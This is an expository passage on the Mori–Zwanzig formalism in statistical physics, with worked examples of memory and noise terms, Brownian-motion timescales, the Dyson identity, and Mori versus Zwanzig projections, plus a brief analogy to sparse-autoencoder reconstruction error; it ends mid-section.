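# The Mori–Zwanzig formalism and the memory and noise left by coarse-graining

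## Describing a large system by a few of its variables

The Mori–Zwanzig formalism is a method of statistical physics for describing a large system by a few of its variables. It rewrites the exact equations of motion of the whole system as an exact equation for the chosen variables. The omitted variables enter this equation through a memory term, which depends on the chosen variables' past, and a fluctuating force. Physicists use the method to derive laws of friction, diffusion and flow from the motion of molecules, and to work out when a simpler equation without memory is accurate enough.

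The usual example of a large system described by a few variables is a small glass bead in water. A microscope can be used to track the bead but not the molecules that strike it, and a cubic millimetre of water holds about 3 × 10¹⁹ molecules. Even so, an equation with one friction constant and a random force describes the bead's motion well. Te Vrugt and Wittkowski (2020) point out in *Projection operators in statistical mechanics* that it is "by no means obvious" that a handful of variables should suffice for so many systems. Their example is flowing water, which engineers describe by its velocity at each point, without reference to molecules.

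### States, observables and distributions

The state of a system is the list of numbers that settles everything about it at one moment. For ℓ point particles in classical mechanics the list has 6ℓ entries: three coordinates and three momenta per particle. The equation of motion gives the rate of change of the state as a function of the state itself,

dx/dt = R(x),

so the state at time zero determines the state at every later time. There is no chance in it anywhere.

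An observable is any quantity u(x) that the state x determines. The bead's position is a simple observable because it consists of just three entries of the list. The force on the bead is more complicated because it depends on where all the nearby molecules are. A reduced description keeps a few quantities, called the resolved variables, and all others are unresolved. For the bead, the resolved variables might be its position and velocity.

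Someone who sees only the resolved variables does not know the full state, because a vast number of molecular arrangements are compatible with the same bead position. Reasoning about the rest of the state requires a probability distribution over initial states. Te Vrugt and Wittkowski explain this distribution through an ensemble, an imagined infinite set of copies of the system with different initial conditions. All the probability in the formalism comes from this distribution, and each copy still follows the deterministic equation of motion.

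As the copies move, their distribution usually changes. In an invariant distribution, the share of copies in each region of possible states stays constant even though the copies move. In *Non-Markovian Optimal Prediction*, Chorin, Hald and Kupferman build their version of the theory on such a distribution. Their main example is the canonical distribution, which describes a system in thermal equilibrium. If H(x) is the energy of state x and T is the temperature in units of energy, the distribution's density is proportional to e^(−H/T), so states with higher energy are less likely.

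### The best approximation from partial knowledge

Write the state as x = (a, b), with a for the resolved variables and b for the unresolved ones. Suppose an observer knows a and wants to estimate a quantity f(a, b). The natural estimate is the average of f over all the values b might have, weighted by how probable each is once a is known. This average is the conditional expectation of f given a. *Conditional Expectations and Renormalization* gives the formula, here in units where T = 1:

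E[f | a] = ∫ f(a, b) e^(−H(a, b)) db / ∫ e^(−H(a, b)) db.

The integrals remove b, and what remains is a function of a only.

A model from Chorin and colleagues makes this concrete. Two oscillators have positions q₁ and q₂, momenta p₁ and p₂, and the energy

H = ½(q₁² + p₁² + q₂² + p₂² + q₁²q₂²).

The last term couples the two oscillators. The force on the first oscillator is −q₁ − q₁q₂², but an observer who sees only that oscillator does not know q₂. With q₁ held fixed, the weight e^(−H) gives q₂ a bell-shaped distribution with mean zero and variance 1/(1 + q₁²). The best estimate of the force is therefore −q₁ − q₁/(1 + q₁²). This estimate includes the unseen oscillator's average pull, which is strongest at q₁ = ±1, but omits its moment-to-moment variation.

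"Best" has an exact meaning here. Among all functions g(a) of the resolved variables, the conditional expectation has the smallest mean-square error. At each fixed value of a, the difference f − E[f | a] averages to zero, so its product with any function of a averages to zero too. Expanding the square then gives

E[(f − g(a))²] = E[(f − E[f | a])²] + E[(E[f | a] − g(a))²].

The first term on the right does not depend on g, and the second vanishes only when g is the conditional expectation.

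This is Pythagoras's theorem with observables instead of vectors. Te Vrugt and Wittkowski start with ordinary vectors, where the projection of y onto the direction of c is the multiple of c closest to y, (y·c / c·c) c. For observables, the average of the product, E[uv], replaces the dot product, so two observables are perpendicular when this average is zero. The projection P replaces any quantity with its best approximation from the resolved variables, and its complement Q = 1 − P gives the remainder. Applying P a second time changes nothing, because the best approximation to a function of the resolved variables is that function itself.

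The projection P depends on which functions of the resolved variables are allowed as approximations. The conditional expectation allows every function, while a common choice that requires less computation allows only linear combinations of the variables.

### The Langevin equation and the bead's time scales

A process has the Markov property if, once its present value is known, knowing its past does not improve predictions of its future. The full state of a mechanical system always has this property, because the equation of motion depends only on the present state. A few variables selected from that state may not have it.

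In 1908 Paul Langevin wrote an equation for the bead with no molecules in it:

m dv/dt = −γv + ξ(t).

Here m is the bead's mass and v its velocity along one direction. The term −γv is friction. For a sphere of radius R in a liquid of viscosity η, Stokes's law gives γ = 6πηR. The term ξ(t) is a random force with mean zero whose values at different moments are uncorrelated, which physicists call white noise. Its strength follows from the friction and the temperature:

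⟨ξ(t)ξ(t′)⟩ = 2γk_BT δ(t − t′),

where the angle brackets denote an average, T is now in kelvin, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and the delta function δ is zero unless t = t′. The same collisions that slow the bead also kick it, and this strength balances the two effects. A bead that starts with velocity v₀ has, at time t, the mean-square velocity

⟨v²⟩ = v₀² e^(−2γt/m) + (k_BT/m)(1 − e^(−2γt/m)),

which tends to the thermal value k_BT/m whatever v₀ was. Langevin put both forces in by hand on physical grounds. The Mori–Zwanzig formalism obtains their counterparts from the equation of motion.

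Averaging the equation removes ξ and leaves v(t) = v₀ e^(−γt/m), so the bead loses its initial velocity over the relaxation time m/γ. For a sphere of density ρ, the mass is (4/3)πR³ρ, and the ratio becomes

m/γ = 2R²ρ / (9η).

A silica bead of radius 0.5 µm and density about 2,000 kg/m³ has a mass m of about 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ kg. In water of viscosity 0.001 Pa·s, its drag coefficient γ is about 9.4 × 10⁻⁹ kg/s, so its relaxation time m/γ is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ s. *Brownian motion at short time scales* (Li and Raizen, 2012) lists the same value, 0.11 µs, and gives the bead's typical thermal speed as about 2 mm/s. The bead therefore moves about 0.2 nm in one relaxation time, less than the width of a water molecule. Einstein concluded in 1907 that nobody could observe such a velocity in practice. *Ultrafast viscosity measurement with ballistic optical tweezers* (2020) reports an experiment that resolved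 the velocity of a silica bead 1.18 µm across in water.

Molecular events are far quicker. Dattagupta and Ghosh (2025), in *Brownian-motion approach to statistical mechanics*, estimate that a single impact lasts less than 10⁻¹⁴ s. In a liquid, a bead of this kind may undergo up to 10²¹ collisions per second, according to *Notes on Brownian motion and related phenomena*, or around 10¹⁴ in one relaxation time. Each collision has little effect, and their sum looks like steady drag plus rapid jitter. This picture fails for very small particles, which, according to *Modeling Brownian Motion as a Timelapse of the Physical, Persistent, Trajectory* (2024), can lose much of their momentum in a few collisions or even one.

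Comparing the bead's relaxation time with the duration of one impact may overstate the gap between the timescales, because molecules in a liquid jostle their neighbours for longer than one impact lasts. In *Emergence of molecular friction in liquids*, Straube, Kowalik and colleagues (2020) simulated liquid water and computed the friction on a single molecule at different frequencies. The friction reached its steady value only when the frequency fell to about 0.1 THz, which corresponds to a period of about 10⁻¹¹ s. That is still about ten thousand times shorter than the bead's relaxation time.

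However, a slower process in the water spoils this separation. A moving bead sets the surrounding liquid swirling, and the swirl keeps pushing the bead afterwards. Li and Raizen give the time scale of this effect as R² times the liquid's density divided by η, which is 0.25 µs for the same bead, more than twice its relaxation time. The force on the bead then depends on its earlier accelerations, and the random force is no longer white. In an experiment they review, Huang and colleagues tracked a resin sphere 2 µm across in water. Its velocity correlations were below the simple Langevin prediction at times under about 1 µs and above it later, in agreement with a theory that includes the liquid's inertia. The ordinary Langevin equation is therefore an approximation even for the bead, and is accurate mainly over longer times.

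Within that approximation, position and velocity together have the Markov property, but position alone does not. Two positions recorded 10 ns apart give the bead's approximate velocity, and so its approximate position 10 ns later, which a single position cannot. If the readings are a millisecond apart, the velocity is randomised between them, and the earlier reading no longer improves the prediction. Whether a description needs memory thus depends on the variables it keeps and on the time scale of interest.

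### Origin of the formalism

The method was developed to derive the equations of large-scale physics, in which friction and diffusion run only one way in time, from molecular equations of motion that work equally well forwards and backwards. Sadao Nakajima used a projection in a quantum theory of transport in 1958. Robert Zwanzig developed the approach in a 1960 paper on irreversibility and applied it to memory effects in irreversible thermodynamics in 1961. In 1965 Hajime Mori gave a linear version for observables, with an equation of the same general form as Langevin's. Physicists have since applied the method to the theory of glasses and to quantum systems in contact with an environment. Widder and Schilling (2026) argue in *Generalised Langevin Dynamics* that physicists often use it in an uncontrolled way, and that a fully rigorous derivation exists only for simple special cases.

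### Neural networks and what their sparse descriptions leave out

A neural network applies a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into the next. The list at a given point, for a given input, is the activation vector there. In a language model, a layer typically contains an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position. Individual entries of these vectors seldom have a clear meaning, so researchers approximate the vectors with a sparse dictionary, a learned set of directions, or features, of which only a few are active at once. The dictionary usually has many more features than the vector has entries (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026). The usual type, the sparse autoencoder, rebuilds an activation vector from its own active features. A transcoder instead computes a sparse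 code from an MLP's input and uses it to approximate the MLP's output (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026).

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds a replacement model by substituting a transcoder, a sparse and interpretable approximation, for every MLP in the network. The approximation is never perfect, and the difference between a true activation or layer output and its sparse approximation is called the reconstruction error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that recording this error on a particular input and adding it back at each layer makes the replacement model match the original exactly on that input. Here too, a few active quantities describe a much larger computation, and a leftover term makes the description exact. It is an open question whether this term is memory and noise in the Mori–Zwanzig sense, with one part that depends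 on the features active in earlier layers and another that comes from what the features never captured.

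## The exact split into Markovian, memory and noise terms

### Eliminating a variable by hand

A system of two variables, one of them hidden, is enough to show where memory and noise come from. Let

x′ = −x + 2y,

y′ = x − 10y,

where the prime marks a rate of change, x is the resolved variable and y is unresolved. Left alone, x would shrink by a factor of e in one unit of time, and y in a tenth of that. Treat x(t) as a given function of time, whatever it turns out to be. The second equation then has a single unknown, and its solution is

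y(t) = e^(−10t) y(0) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−10(t−s)) x(s) ds.

The first part is what remains of y's starting value. The integral collects everything that x has fed into y since then, with older contributions fading. Substituting this for y in the first equation gives

x′(t) = −x(t) + ∫₀ᵗ 2e^(−10(t−s)) x(s) ds + 2e^(−10t) y(0).

Apart from the number y(0), this equation involves only x. The first term, −x(t), is the Markovian term, because it depends only on the present value of x. The integral is the memory term. The memory kernel, K(τ) = 2e^(−10τ), weights the value x had a time τ earlier. The weight is 2 at the present moment, 0.74 at a lag of 0.1 and 0.013 at a lag of 0.5. The last term, which depends on the hidden starting value y(0), is the noise term.

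*The Mori-Zwanzig Formalism and Stochastic Modelling of Multiscale Dynamical Systems* (Witteveen, 2016) carries out the same elimination for any pair of linear equations x′ = a₁₁x + a₁₂y and y′ = a₂₁x + a₂₂y. The kernel is a₁₂ e^(a₂₂τ) a₂₁. Its factors, from right to left, represent the effect of x on y, the evolution of that effect in y over a time τ, and its effect back on x. Memory therefore requires coupling in both directions. If y acts on x but x does not act on y, then a₂₁ = 0, and the reduced equation has noise but no memory.

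If x(0) = 1 and y(0) = 0, solving the original pair of equations gives x = 0.447 and x′ = −0.350 at time 1. In the reduced equation, the Markovian term at that time is −0.447, the memory term is +0.097 and the noise term is zero, which add up to the same −0.350. If y(0) = 1 instead, x still starts at 1, but its initial rate of change is +1 rather than −1. The noise term accounts for the whole difference, starting at 2 and falling below 0.0001 by time 1. It is not random once y(0) is fixed, but an observer who sees only x cannot compute it.

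### The Liouville operator

The elimination worked because the second equation is linear in y. When the unresolved variables obey nonlinear equations, we usually have no formula to substitute for them. The Mori–Zwanzig derivation avoids this problem by following observables instead of states through time.

Write z for the full state, since x is now in use, and dz/dt = R(z) for its equation of motion. By the chain rule, an observable u changes at the rate

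d/dt u(z(t)) = Σⱼ Rⱼ(z(t)) ∂u/∂zⱼ(z(t)).

The right-hand side is another observable, evaluated at the current state. The Liouville operator L is the rule that turns u into this new observable:

Lu = Σⱼ Rⱼ ∂u/∂zⱼ.

In the example, Lx = −x + 2y and Ly = x − 10y, which are the right-hand sides of the two equations of motion. The rule also gives L(x²) = 2x(−x + 2y). L is linear even when R is nonlinear, so L(u + v) = Lu + Lv for any functions u and v. But L acts on functions of the state, which form an infinite-dimensional space, while R acts on a finite list of numbers.

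The operator e^(tL) carries an observable forward by a time t. Applied to u, it gives the function whose value at z is the value u will have at time t if the system starts from z. Zhu and Venturi (2019), in *Generalized Langevin equations for systems with local interactions*, also call it the Koopman operator. The exponential notation is apt because

d/dt e^(tL)u = L e^(tL)u = e^(tL) Lu,

just as for the exponential of a number. The resemblance has limits. Widder and Schilling caution that in most cases the familiar power series does not represent this operator. L contains derivatives, and a derivative can turn a small, rapidly varying function into a very large one. Zhu and Venturi give a definition that survives this, as the limit of (1 − tL/q)^(−q) when q grows without bound.

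### The general derivation

Let A be a resolved variable. Its rate of change at time t is e^(tL)LA. Since P + Q = 1, this splits into two parts:

d/dt e^(tL)A = e^(tL)PLA + e^(tL)QLA.

The first term is Markovian because PLA is a function of the resolved variables only, and e^(tL) evaluates it at their values at time t. In the second term, QLA is the part of the rate of change that the resolved variables cannot account for at time zero. But as the system moves, the resolved variables influence the unresolved ones, as x did when it fed into y. By time t, e^(tL)QLA therefore depends on both the past values of the resolved variables and the starting values of the unresolved ones.

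To separate the two, the derivation introduces a modified evolution, the orthogonal dynamics. It follows the rule dw/dt = QLw in place of dw/dt = Lw. At every instant, Q removes whatever the resolved variables could account for. The operator e^(tQL) carries an observable forward under this rule, and its relation to the true evolution is the Dyson identity:

e^(tL) = e^(tQL) + ∫₀ᵗ e^((t−s)L) PL e^(sQL) ds.

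The proof takes a few lines. Consider the product

G(s) = e^((t−s)L) e^(sQL),

which uses the orthogonal dynamics for a time s and the true dynamics for the remaining t − s. At s = 0 it equals e^(tL), and at s = t it equals e^(tQL). Differentiating with the product rule gives

dG/ds = −e^((t−s)L) L e^(sQL) + e^((t−s)L) QL e^(sQL) = −e^((t−s)L) PL e^(sQL),

because L − QL = PL. Integrating both sides from s = 0 to s = t gives e^(tQL) − e^(tL) on the left and minus the Dyson integral on the right, and rearranging yields the identity. NYU's *Lecture 11* reaches it by another route. A Laplace transform turns each exponential into the inverse of an operator, and the identity becomes an algebraic rule for the inverse of a sum. According to *On the generalized Langevin equation and the Mori projection operator technique* (2025), physicists attach the name of Kawasaki, Dyson or Duhamel to the identity,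 depending on their background.

Applying the identity to QLA turns the troublesome second term into two. Write

F(t) = e^(tQL)QLA

for the result of carrying QLA forward under the orthogonal dynamics. The rate of change of A is then

d/dt A(t) = e^(tL)PLA + ∫₀ᵗ e^((t−s)L) PLF(s) ds + F(t).

This is the generalized Langevin equation, where F(t) is the noise term. F(t) equals QLA at t = 0, and everything added to it later has passed through Q, so PF(t) = 0 at all times. The best estimate of the noise from the initial resolved variables is therefore always zero.

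The integral is the memory term because of the operator P inside it. For each lag s, PLF(s) is a function of the resolved variables only, and e^((t−s)L) evaluates that function at their values at time t − s. Adding up over s collects contributions from the whole past back to time zero. *Ergodic properties of quasi-Markovian generalized Langevin equations with configuration dependent noise* (2018) writes the general result for resolved variables u and unresolved variables v as

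u′(t) = f̄(u(t)) + ∫₀ᵗ K(u(t − s), s) ds + η(u(0), v(0), t).

The kernel K can depend nonlinearly on the past values of u. When P projects onto linear combinations of the resolved variables, K reduces to a weight multiplying u(t − s), as in the two-variable example.

### The derivation applied to two examples

In the two-variable example, suppose that y(0) has mean zero whatever x(0) is. The projection P then replaces y by zero in any linear expression. With A = x, the steps are:

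- LA = −x + 2y, so PLA = −x and QLA = 2y.
- QLy = Q(x − 10y) = −10y. Under the orthogonal dynamics y therefore decays as e^(−10t), and the noise term is F(t) = 2e^(−10t) y(0).
- PLF(s) = 2e^(−10s) P(x − 10y) = 2e^(−10s) x, so the memory term is ∫₀ᵗ 2e^(−10s) x(t − s) ds.

Replacing s by t − s in the last integral gives the memory term found by hand, and the other two terms match as well.

This calculation also shows how the orthogonal dynamics differs from the real motion of the unresolved variable. With x(0) = y(0) = 1, the true value of y at time 1 is about 0.059, because x keeps driving it, while the orthogonal dynamics gives e^(−10), or about 0.00005. The orthogonal dynamics is a rule for observables, and in general it does not correspond to any motion of states. Here it evolves y as if x stayed at zero, but it does not evolve y² that way. If y followed y′ = −10y, then y² would change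 at the rate −20y². Instead, L(y²) = 2xy − 20y², and Q subtracts only a constant from this, so the term 2xy remains.

For a nonlinear case, take the two coupled oscillators of Chorin and colleagues, with q₁ and p₁ resolved, and let A = p₁. Then LA is the force on the first oscillator, −q₁ − q₁q₂², and PLA is its best estimate, −q₁ − q₁/(1 + q₁²). The noise term starts as the difference:

F(0) = q₁/(1 + q₁²) − q₁q₂².

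Applying L once more and averaging over the hidden oscillator gives the integrand of the memory term at zero lag:

PLF(0) = −2q₁²p₁ / (1 + q₁²)².

This expression has the opposite sign to the momentum p₁, so it acts as friction. It vanishes at q₁ = 0, where the coupling exerts no force on the first oscillator, and for a given momentum it is strongest at q₁ = ±1. The equations of motion conserve energy and contain no friction. Friction appears in the reduced equation because the first oscillator's motion disturbs the hidden one, which then pushes back.

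The kernel at later lags requires F(s), and each further application of QL produces a longer expression. Chorin and colleagues instead approximate the orthogonal dynamics.

### What "exact" means

The generalized Langevin equation holds for every initial state and at every later time. The derivation does not assume that the unresolved variables are fast, numerous or random, and one hidden variable was enough in the example. Averages enter only through P, which determines how the rate of change is split among the three terms. A different projection splits it differently, but the terms still have the same sum.

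The equation is exact but can still be impossible to use. The lecture notes *Projection Operator The Mori-Zwanzig method of projection operators* (2025) point out that it is not closed, because the memory function is a new unknown. They obtain Langevin's equation for the bead only by postulating a memory of zero duration.

The noise term is F itself, and the memory term contains F at every lag. Computing either term therefore requires solving the orthogonal dynamics, whose equation still involves all the variables of the system and is generally no easier to solve than the original. Zhu and Venturi observe that the orthogonal dynamics usually varies as strongly as the quantity of interest and on the same time scales.

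One approach is to expand e^(tQL) in powers of QL, which requires only the equations of motion. Zhu and Venturi report that the series converges at all times for linear systems. For nonlinear systems, convergence is guaranteed only for a limited time that depends on the system and the observable. Even a convergent series may be awkward to use. In the two-variable example, the expansion is the ordinary series for e^(−10t). At t = 1 its largest terms are about 2,800 in size, but the whole series sums to about 0.00005.

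Averaging the equation makes it simpler. Applying P to both sides removes the noise term, because PF(t) = 0. In the example this leaves an equation for the mean of x over all the unknown starting values of y:

⟨x⟩′ = −⟨x⟩ + ∫₀ᵗ 2e^(−10(t−s)) ⟨x(s)⟩ ds.

The equation for the average of x still contains the memory term, so predicting even the average requires the history of x. For nonlinear systems this equation is usually not closed, because the mean of a nonlinear function of x is not that function of the mean.

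### Whether the orthogonal dynamics exists

The proof of the Dyson identity assumed that e^(tQL) is a well-defined operator. The operator e^(tL) certainly is, since it describes the motion of the system itself. But no physical system moves according to QL, so it is not obvious that dw/dt = QLw has a solution, or that the solution is unique. *On the generalized Langevin equation and the Mori projection operator technique* quotes the mathematicians Dror Givon, Ole Hald and Raz Kupferman, who remarked that this "has always been taken for granted".

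Givon, Hald and Kupferman (2005), in *Existence proof for orthogonal dynamics and the Mori-zwanzig formalism*, proved that the orthogonal dynamics equation has solutions for Hamiltonian systems. If P projects onto a finite-dimensional space, such as the linear combinations of a few observables, the equation has classical solutions, which are differentiable and satisfy it at every moment. For all other orthogonal projections, they proved the existence of weak solutions, which satisfy the equation only after averaging against smooth test functions. The conditional expectation generally falls in this second group because it projects onto the space of all functions of the resolved variables, which is infinite-dimensional.

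The finite case is easier for a reason that is simple to see with one resolved observable A. The projection PLw is then always a multiple of A, say c(t)A, and the orthogonal dynamics becomes dw/dt = Lw − c(t)A. Its solution is

w(t) = e^(tL)w(0) − ∫₀ᵗ e^((t−s)L)A c(s) ds,

which uses only the true dynamics. The remaining unknown is c(t), a single number at each time. Projecting Lw(t) onto A gives an equation for c(t) in terms of its own earlier values, known as a linear Volterra equation, and under mild conditions such an equation has exactly one solution.

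This shortcut does not work for infinite-dimensional projections. Widder and Schilling explain that PL is then typically unbounded, so it can turn observables of modest size into arbitrarily large ones. One standard theorem would still apply if PL were smaller than L by a fixed margin, but a projection guarantees only that PLw is no larger than Lw. Widder and Schilling regard the existence of a unique continuous solution as an open problem, and they know of no work on whether the weak solutions of Givon and colleagues are unique. They say that anyone who applies the Dyson identity in this setting is assuming that it has a unique solution. *Mori-Zwanzig formalism* (2026) gives another existence proof for weak solutions.

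The gap limits general claims about nonlinear projections, but it does not affect every use of the method. In the two-variable example, L and Q act on linear expressions in x and y as 2 × 2 matrices, and the exponential of a matrix always exists.

### The objection that nothing has been gained

Because the Dyson identity holds wherever the orthogonal dynamics exists, it cannot distinguish a good reduced description from a bad one. Suppose the observer in the example keeps y and hides x. The same steps give

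y′(t) = −10y(t) + ∫₀ᵗ 2e^(−(t−s)) y(s) ds + e^(−t) x(0).

This equation is just as exact, but its memory lasts ten times longer than y would by itself, and the noise fades just as slowly. A critic can fairly object that the formalism has rewritten the problem without solving it.

*Mori-Zwanzig Formalisms* (2021), a notebook on the subject, raises the question of how much of the method involves physics and how much would work for any dynamical system, or even any random process. It cites a 1967 paper by Philip Pechukas, who derived the form of the equation without using mechanics, assuming only that the statistics of A(t) do not change over time and that A(t) has a rate of change in the mean-square sense.

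Such an argument can start from the correlation function C(t), the average of A(t)A(0) over copies of the system. Choose a constant Ω and a function K(s) that satisfy

C′(t) = ΩC(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(s)C(t − s) ds.

For a known C this is again a Volterra problem, so K exists and is unique. We then define F(t) as what remains of A′(t) after subtracting ΩA(t) and the matching memory integral. By construction, F(t) is uncorrelated with A(0), and the result has the form of Mori's linear equation. Widder and Schilling similarly conclude that all the properties of Mori's equation follow from the theory of Volterra equations, without projection operators. A fluctuating temperature record could satisfy such an equation, as a bead in water does.

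In *Remarks on Non-Markov Processes* (1998), the physicist N. G. van Kampen raised a related objection to "master equations with memory", which describe how probabilities change in time. He argued that such an equation does not define a process, that it cannot hold for every starting time, and that its memory term does not prove the process is non-Markovian. His point about starting times also applies to projection derivations, though he was not writing about them.

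In the example, the split relies on y having mean zero at time zero. Suppose the system starts from x(0) = 1 and y(0) = 0. By time 1, the influence of x has raised y to 0.048. Restarting the equation then, with y again assumed to be zero on average, would give x′ = −0.447 instead of the correct −0.350. The memory integral cannot simply be restarted at a later time, because y still depends on the earlier values of x that the new integral would omit.

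The identity alone does not give Langevin's equation either. *Microscopic theory of brownian motion* reports that, for a heavy particle in a bath of light molecules, Mori's kernel for the particle's momentum decays on the slow time scale of the momentum itself, not quickly as is usually expected. This happens because the momentum couples to its own nonlinear powers, which the linear projection leaves among the unresolved quantities. Deriving Langevin's equation from Mori's therefore requires a detailed study of the kernel. Van Kampen and Oppenheim (1986), in *Brownian motion as a problem of eliminating fast variables*, took a more direct route, using the particle's large mass from the start to eliminate the fast motion of the molecules. They obtained a result equivalent to Langevin's equation plus higher-order corrections. Their derivation relies on the large mass, which is a physical fact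 that an operator identity does not contain.

The formalism is useful because it restricts the form of a reduced equation. A modeller guessing the equation could choose the deterministic part, the memory and the noise separately, but the derivation removes much of this freedom. The Markovian term must be PLA, an average that the modeller can compute from the probability distribution without fitting anything, as with the force on the first oscillator. Memory and noise both come from the same F, so they cannot vary independently, and under further conditions this link becomes the fluctuation–dissipation relation. The condition PF(t) = 0 also gives a test for fitted models. If the initial resolved variables help to predict the leftover force, part of that force is not noise and belongs elsewhere in the equation.

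People who compute with the formalism tend to use the exact equation as a starting point. *On the estimation of the Mori-Zwanzig memory integral* (2017) starts from it to solve directly for the quantities of interest, and identifies approximating the memory integral as a main difficulty. Witteveen considers weather and climate models, which often use random terms to represent processes too small to resolve. Those processes are not much faster than the resolved ones, so a modeller has reason to estimate a memory term as well.

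Given this objection, the identity can't be said to explain friction or randomness, but the equation remains useful as a template for models. Its usefulness depends on the resolved variables, and te Vrugt and Wittkowski stress that the formalism cannot determine which ones to keep. They say the 
set must include all the slow macroscopic quantities if the equation is to have no memory, and for a fluid they suggest the densities of mass, momentum and energy. An equation that keeps only the mass density is still exact, but dropping its memory means assuming that momentum and energy settle on the time scale on which the mass density changes.

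## How the choice of projection changes the split

After choosing the resolved variables, a modeller must also choose the projection, which determines how those variables' rate of change is divided among the Markovian, memory and noise terms.

### Zwanzig's projection and Mori's projection

Let a stand for the resolved variables, and let ⟨g, h⟩ be the average of the product gh over the initial states. Zwanzig's projection is the conditional expectation,

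(Pg)(a) = E[g | a],

which can be any function of a. Mori's projection allows only linear functions:

Pg = ⟨g, a⟩⟨a, a⟩⁻¹ a.

With one resolved variable, measured from its mean, ⟨g, a⟩/⟨a, a⟩ is the slope of the straight line that best fits g against a. With several, ⟨a, a⟩ is the matrix of their average products, and multiplying by its inverse corrects for correlations between them, so that shared information isn't counted twice. Mori's projection needs only these few averages, while Zwanzig's needs a separate average of g at every value of a, which takes far more data once a has more than a few components.

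The two projections agree on any quantity whose conditional expectation is linear. If all the variables have a joint Gaussian distribution, this includes every linear combination of them. Glatzel and Schilling (2021), in *The Interplay between Memory and Potentials of Mean Force*, describe a more general connection. Take a complete set of functions f₁(a), f₂(a), … that are perpendicular to one another and have an average square of one. Zwanzig's projection is then

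Pg = Σᵢ ⟨g, fᵢ⟩ fᵢ(a),

which is Mori's projection onto infinitely many variables fᵢ. Keeping a finite number of these functions gives a projection between the two, and Gouasmi, Parish and Duraisamy (2016), in *A Priori Estimation Of Memory Effects In Coarse-Grained Nonlinear Systems*, list this as a way to approximate the conditional expectation.

### The two-variable example with correlated starting values

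The earlier split of x′ = −x + 2y, y′ = x − 10y assumed that y(0) averages zero whatever x(0) is. Suppose instead that x(0) and y(0) have mean zero, unit variance and a correlation of 0.5. The best linear guess for y is now x/2, so Mori's projection onto x replaces y with x/2. The derivation runs as follows:

- Lx = −x + 2y, so PLx = −x + x = 0, and the Markovian term vanishes.
- The remainder is QLx = 2y − x = 2w, where w = y − x/2 is the part of y that x does not predict.
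- The rate of change of w is Lw = (x − 10y) − ½(−x + 2y) = −4x − 11w. P keeps −4x, and Q keeps −11w.
- Under the orthogonal dynamics w decays as e^(−11t), so the noise term is F(t) = 2e^(−11t) w(0).
- PLF(s) = 2e^(−11s)(−4x) = −8e^(−11s) x, which gives the memory term.

The reduced equation is therefore

x′(t) = −∫₀ᵗ 8e^(−11(t−s)) x(s) ds + e^(−11t) [2y(0) − x(0)].

In the earlier equation, the Markovian term −x(t) damps x immediately, and the weak memory term +∫₀ᵗ 2e^(−10(t−s)) x(s) ds opposes that damping. The new equation has no immediate damping, so once the noise has faded, the memory term alone determines how fast x changes.

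To check that the motion is the same, insert x = e^(λt) into both equations. In the new one the memory integral contributes −8e^(λt)/(λ + 11), plus a part that decays as e^(−11t) and cancels against the noise. This leaves λ = −8/(λ + 11). The same step in the earlier equation gives λ = −1 + 2/(λ + 10). Both rearrange to

λ² + 11λ + 8 = 0,

with roots −0.783 and −10.217, which are the decay rates of the original pair. The numbers agree as well. From x(0) = 1 and y(0) = 0, the rate of change of x at time 1 is −0.350. The earlier split made this up from −0.447 and +0.097, while in the new one the memory term supplies practically all of it.

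For a general correlation c between x(0) and y(0), the Markovian coefficient is 2c − 1 and the kernel is 2(1 − 9c − 2c²)e^(−(10+2c)τ). One value of c removes the memory entirely:

| Correlation c | Markovian term | Memory kernel K(τ) | Noise term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −x(t) | 2e^(−10τ) | 2e^(−10t) y(0) |
| 0.108 | −0.783 x(t) | 0 | 2e^(−10.2t) [y(0) − 0.108 x(0)] |
| 0.5 | 0 | −8e^(−11τ) | 2e^(−11t) [y(0) − 0.5 x(0)] |

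When c ≈ 0.108, the Markovian coefficient equals the slower of the two decay rates, and the hidden variable enters only through the noise. The equations of motion are the same in all three rows, so the amount of memory in a reduced equation depends on the probability distribution used to compute the averages as well as on those equations.

### The potential of mean force

In this linear example, Mori's and Zwanzig's projections give the same result if the starting values are Gaussian. They differ when the forces are nonlinear, most clearly in the Markovian term.

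Let ρ(x) be the probability density of a resolved position x in thermal equilibrium. The potential of mean force is

W(x) = −k_BT ln ρ(x),

so it is low where the system spends much of its time and high where it seldom goes. Its slope gives the average force. The density ρ(x) is proportional to the integral of e^(−H/k_BT) over all the other variables, and differentiating with respect to x brings down a factor −(∂H/∂x)/k_BT inside the integral. Dividing by ρ(x) turns the integral into a conditional expectation, and the result is

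−W′(x) = E[−∂H/∂x | x].

The right-hand side is Zwanzig's projection of the force on x, so his Markovian term is the force from the potential of mean force, whatever the shape of that potential.

For the two coupled oscillators of Chorin and colleagues, W(q₁) = ½q₁² + ½ ln(1 + q₁²), and Zwanzig's projection gives the force found earlier, −W′(q₁) = −q₁ − q₁/(1 + q₁²). Mori's projection gives a linear restoring force −kq₁. Integration by parts gives k = k_BT/⟨q₁²⟩, so k depends on the distribution of q₁ only through its variance. Here k_BT = 1 and ⟨q₁²⟩ ≈ 0.715, so k is about 1.40. At q₁ = 0.5 Mori's force is −0.70 and Zwanzig's is −0.90; at q₁ = 2 they are −2.80 and −2.40. With Mori's projection, the memory and noise terms have to account for this difference.

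The discrepancy is larger for a molecule with two equally stable shapes. Its potential of mean force has two valleys with a barrier between them. The Markovian force in Zwanzig's equation pulls the molecule into the nearer valley, while the one in Mori's pulls it towards the average position, which is the top of the barrier. Mori's equation is still exact, but its memory and noise terms now have to account for the molecule's tendency to stay in a valley.

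Resolved variables often combine many coordinates, and the simple formula then holds only under certain conditions. Glatzel and Schilling require the kinetic energy to have its usual form with constant masses, and the potential energy to depend only on positions. Each resolved position must be a weighted sum of atomic positions, such as the centre of mass of a group of atoms, and no atom may belong to two groups. The projection must also keep the velocities of these positions. For coordinates such as angles and distances, which do not meet these conditions, Héry, Tepper and Netz (2026), in *Comparison of different exact generalized Langevin equations*, derive an effective mass M(x) = k_BT/E[v² | x], where v is the velocity of the coordinate. If this mass varies with x, the potential that supplies the force gains an extra term k_BT ln M(x).

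### The dispute over a nonlinear force with linear memory

Many models of polymers and proteins combine the potential of mean force with a linear memory term:

m x″(t) = −W′(x(t)) − ∫₀ᵗ K(t − s) x′(s) ds + F(t).

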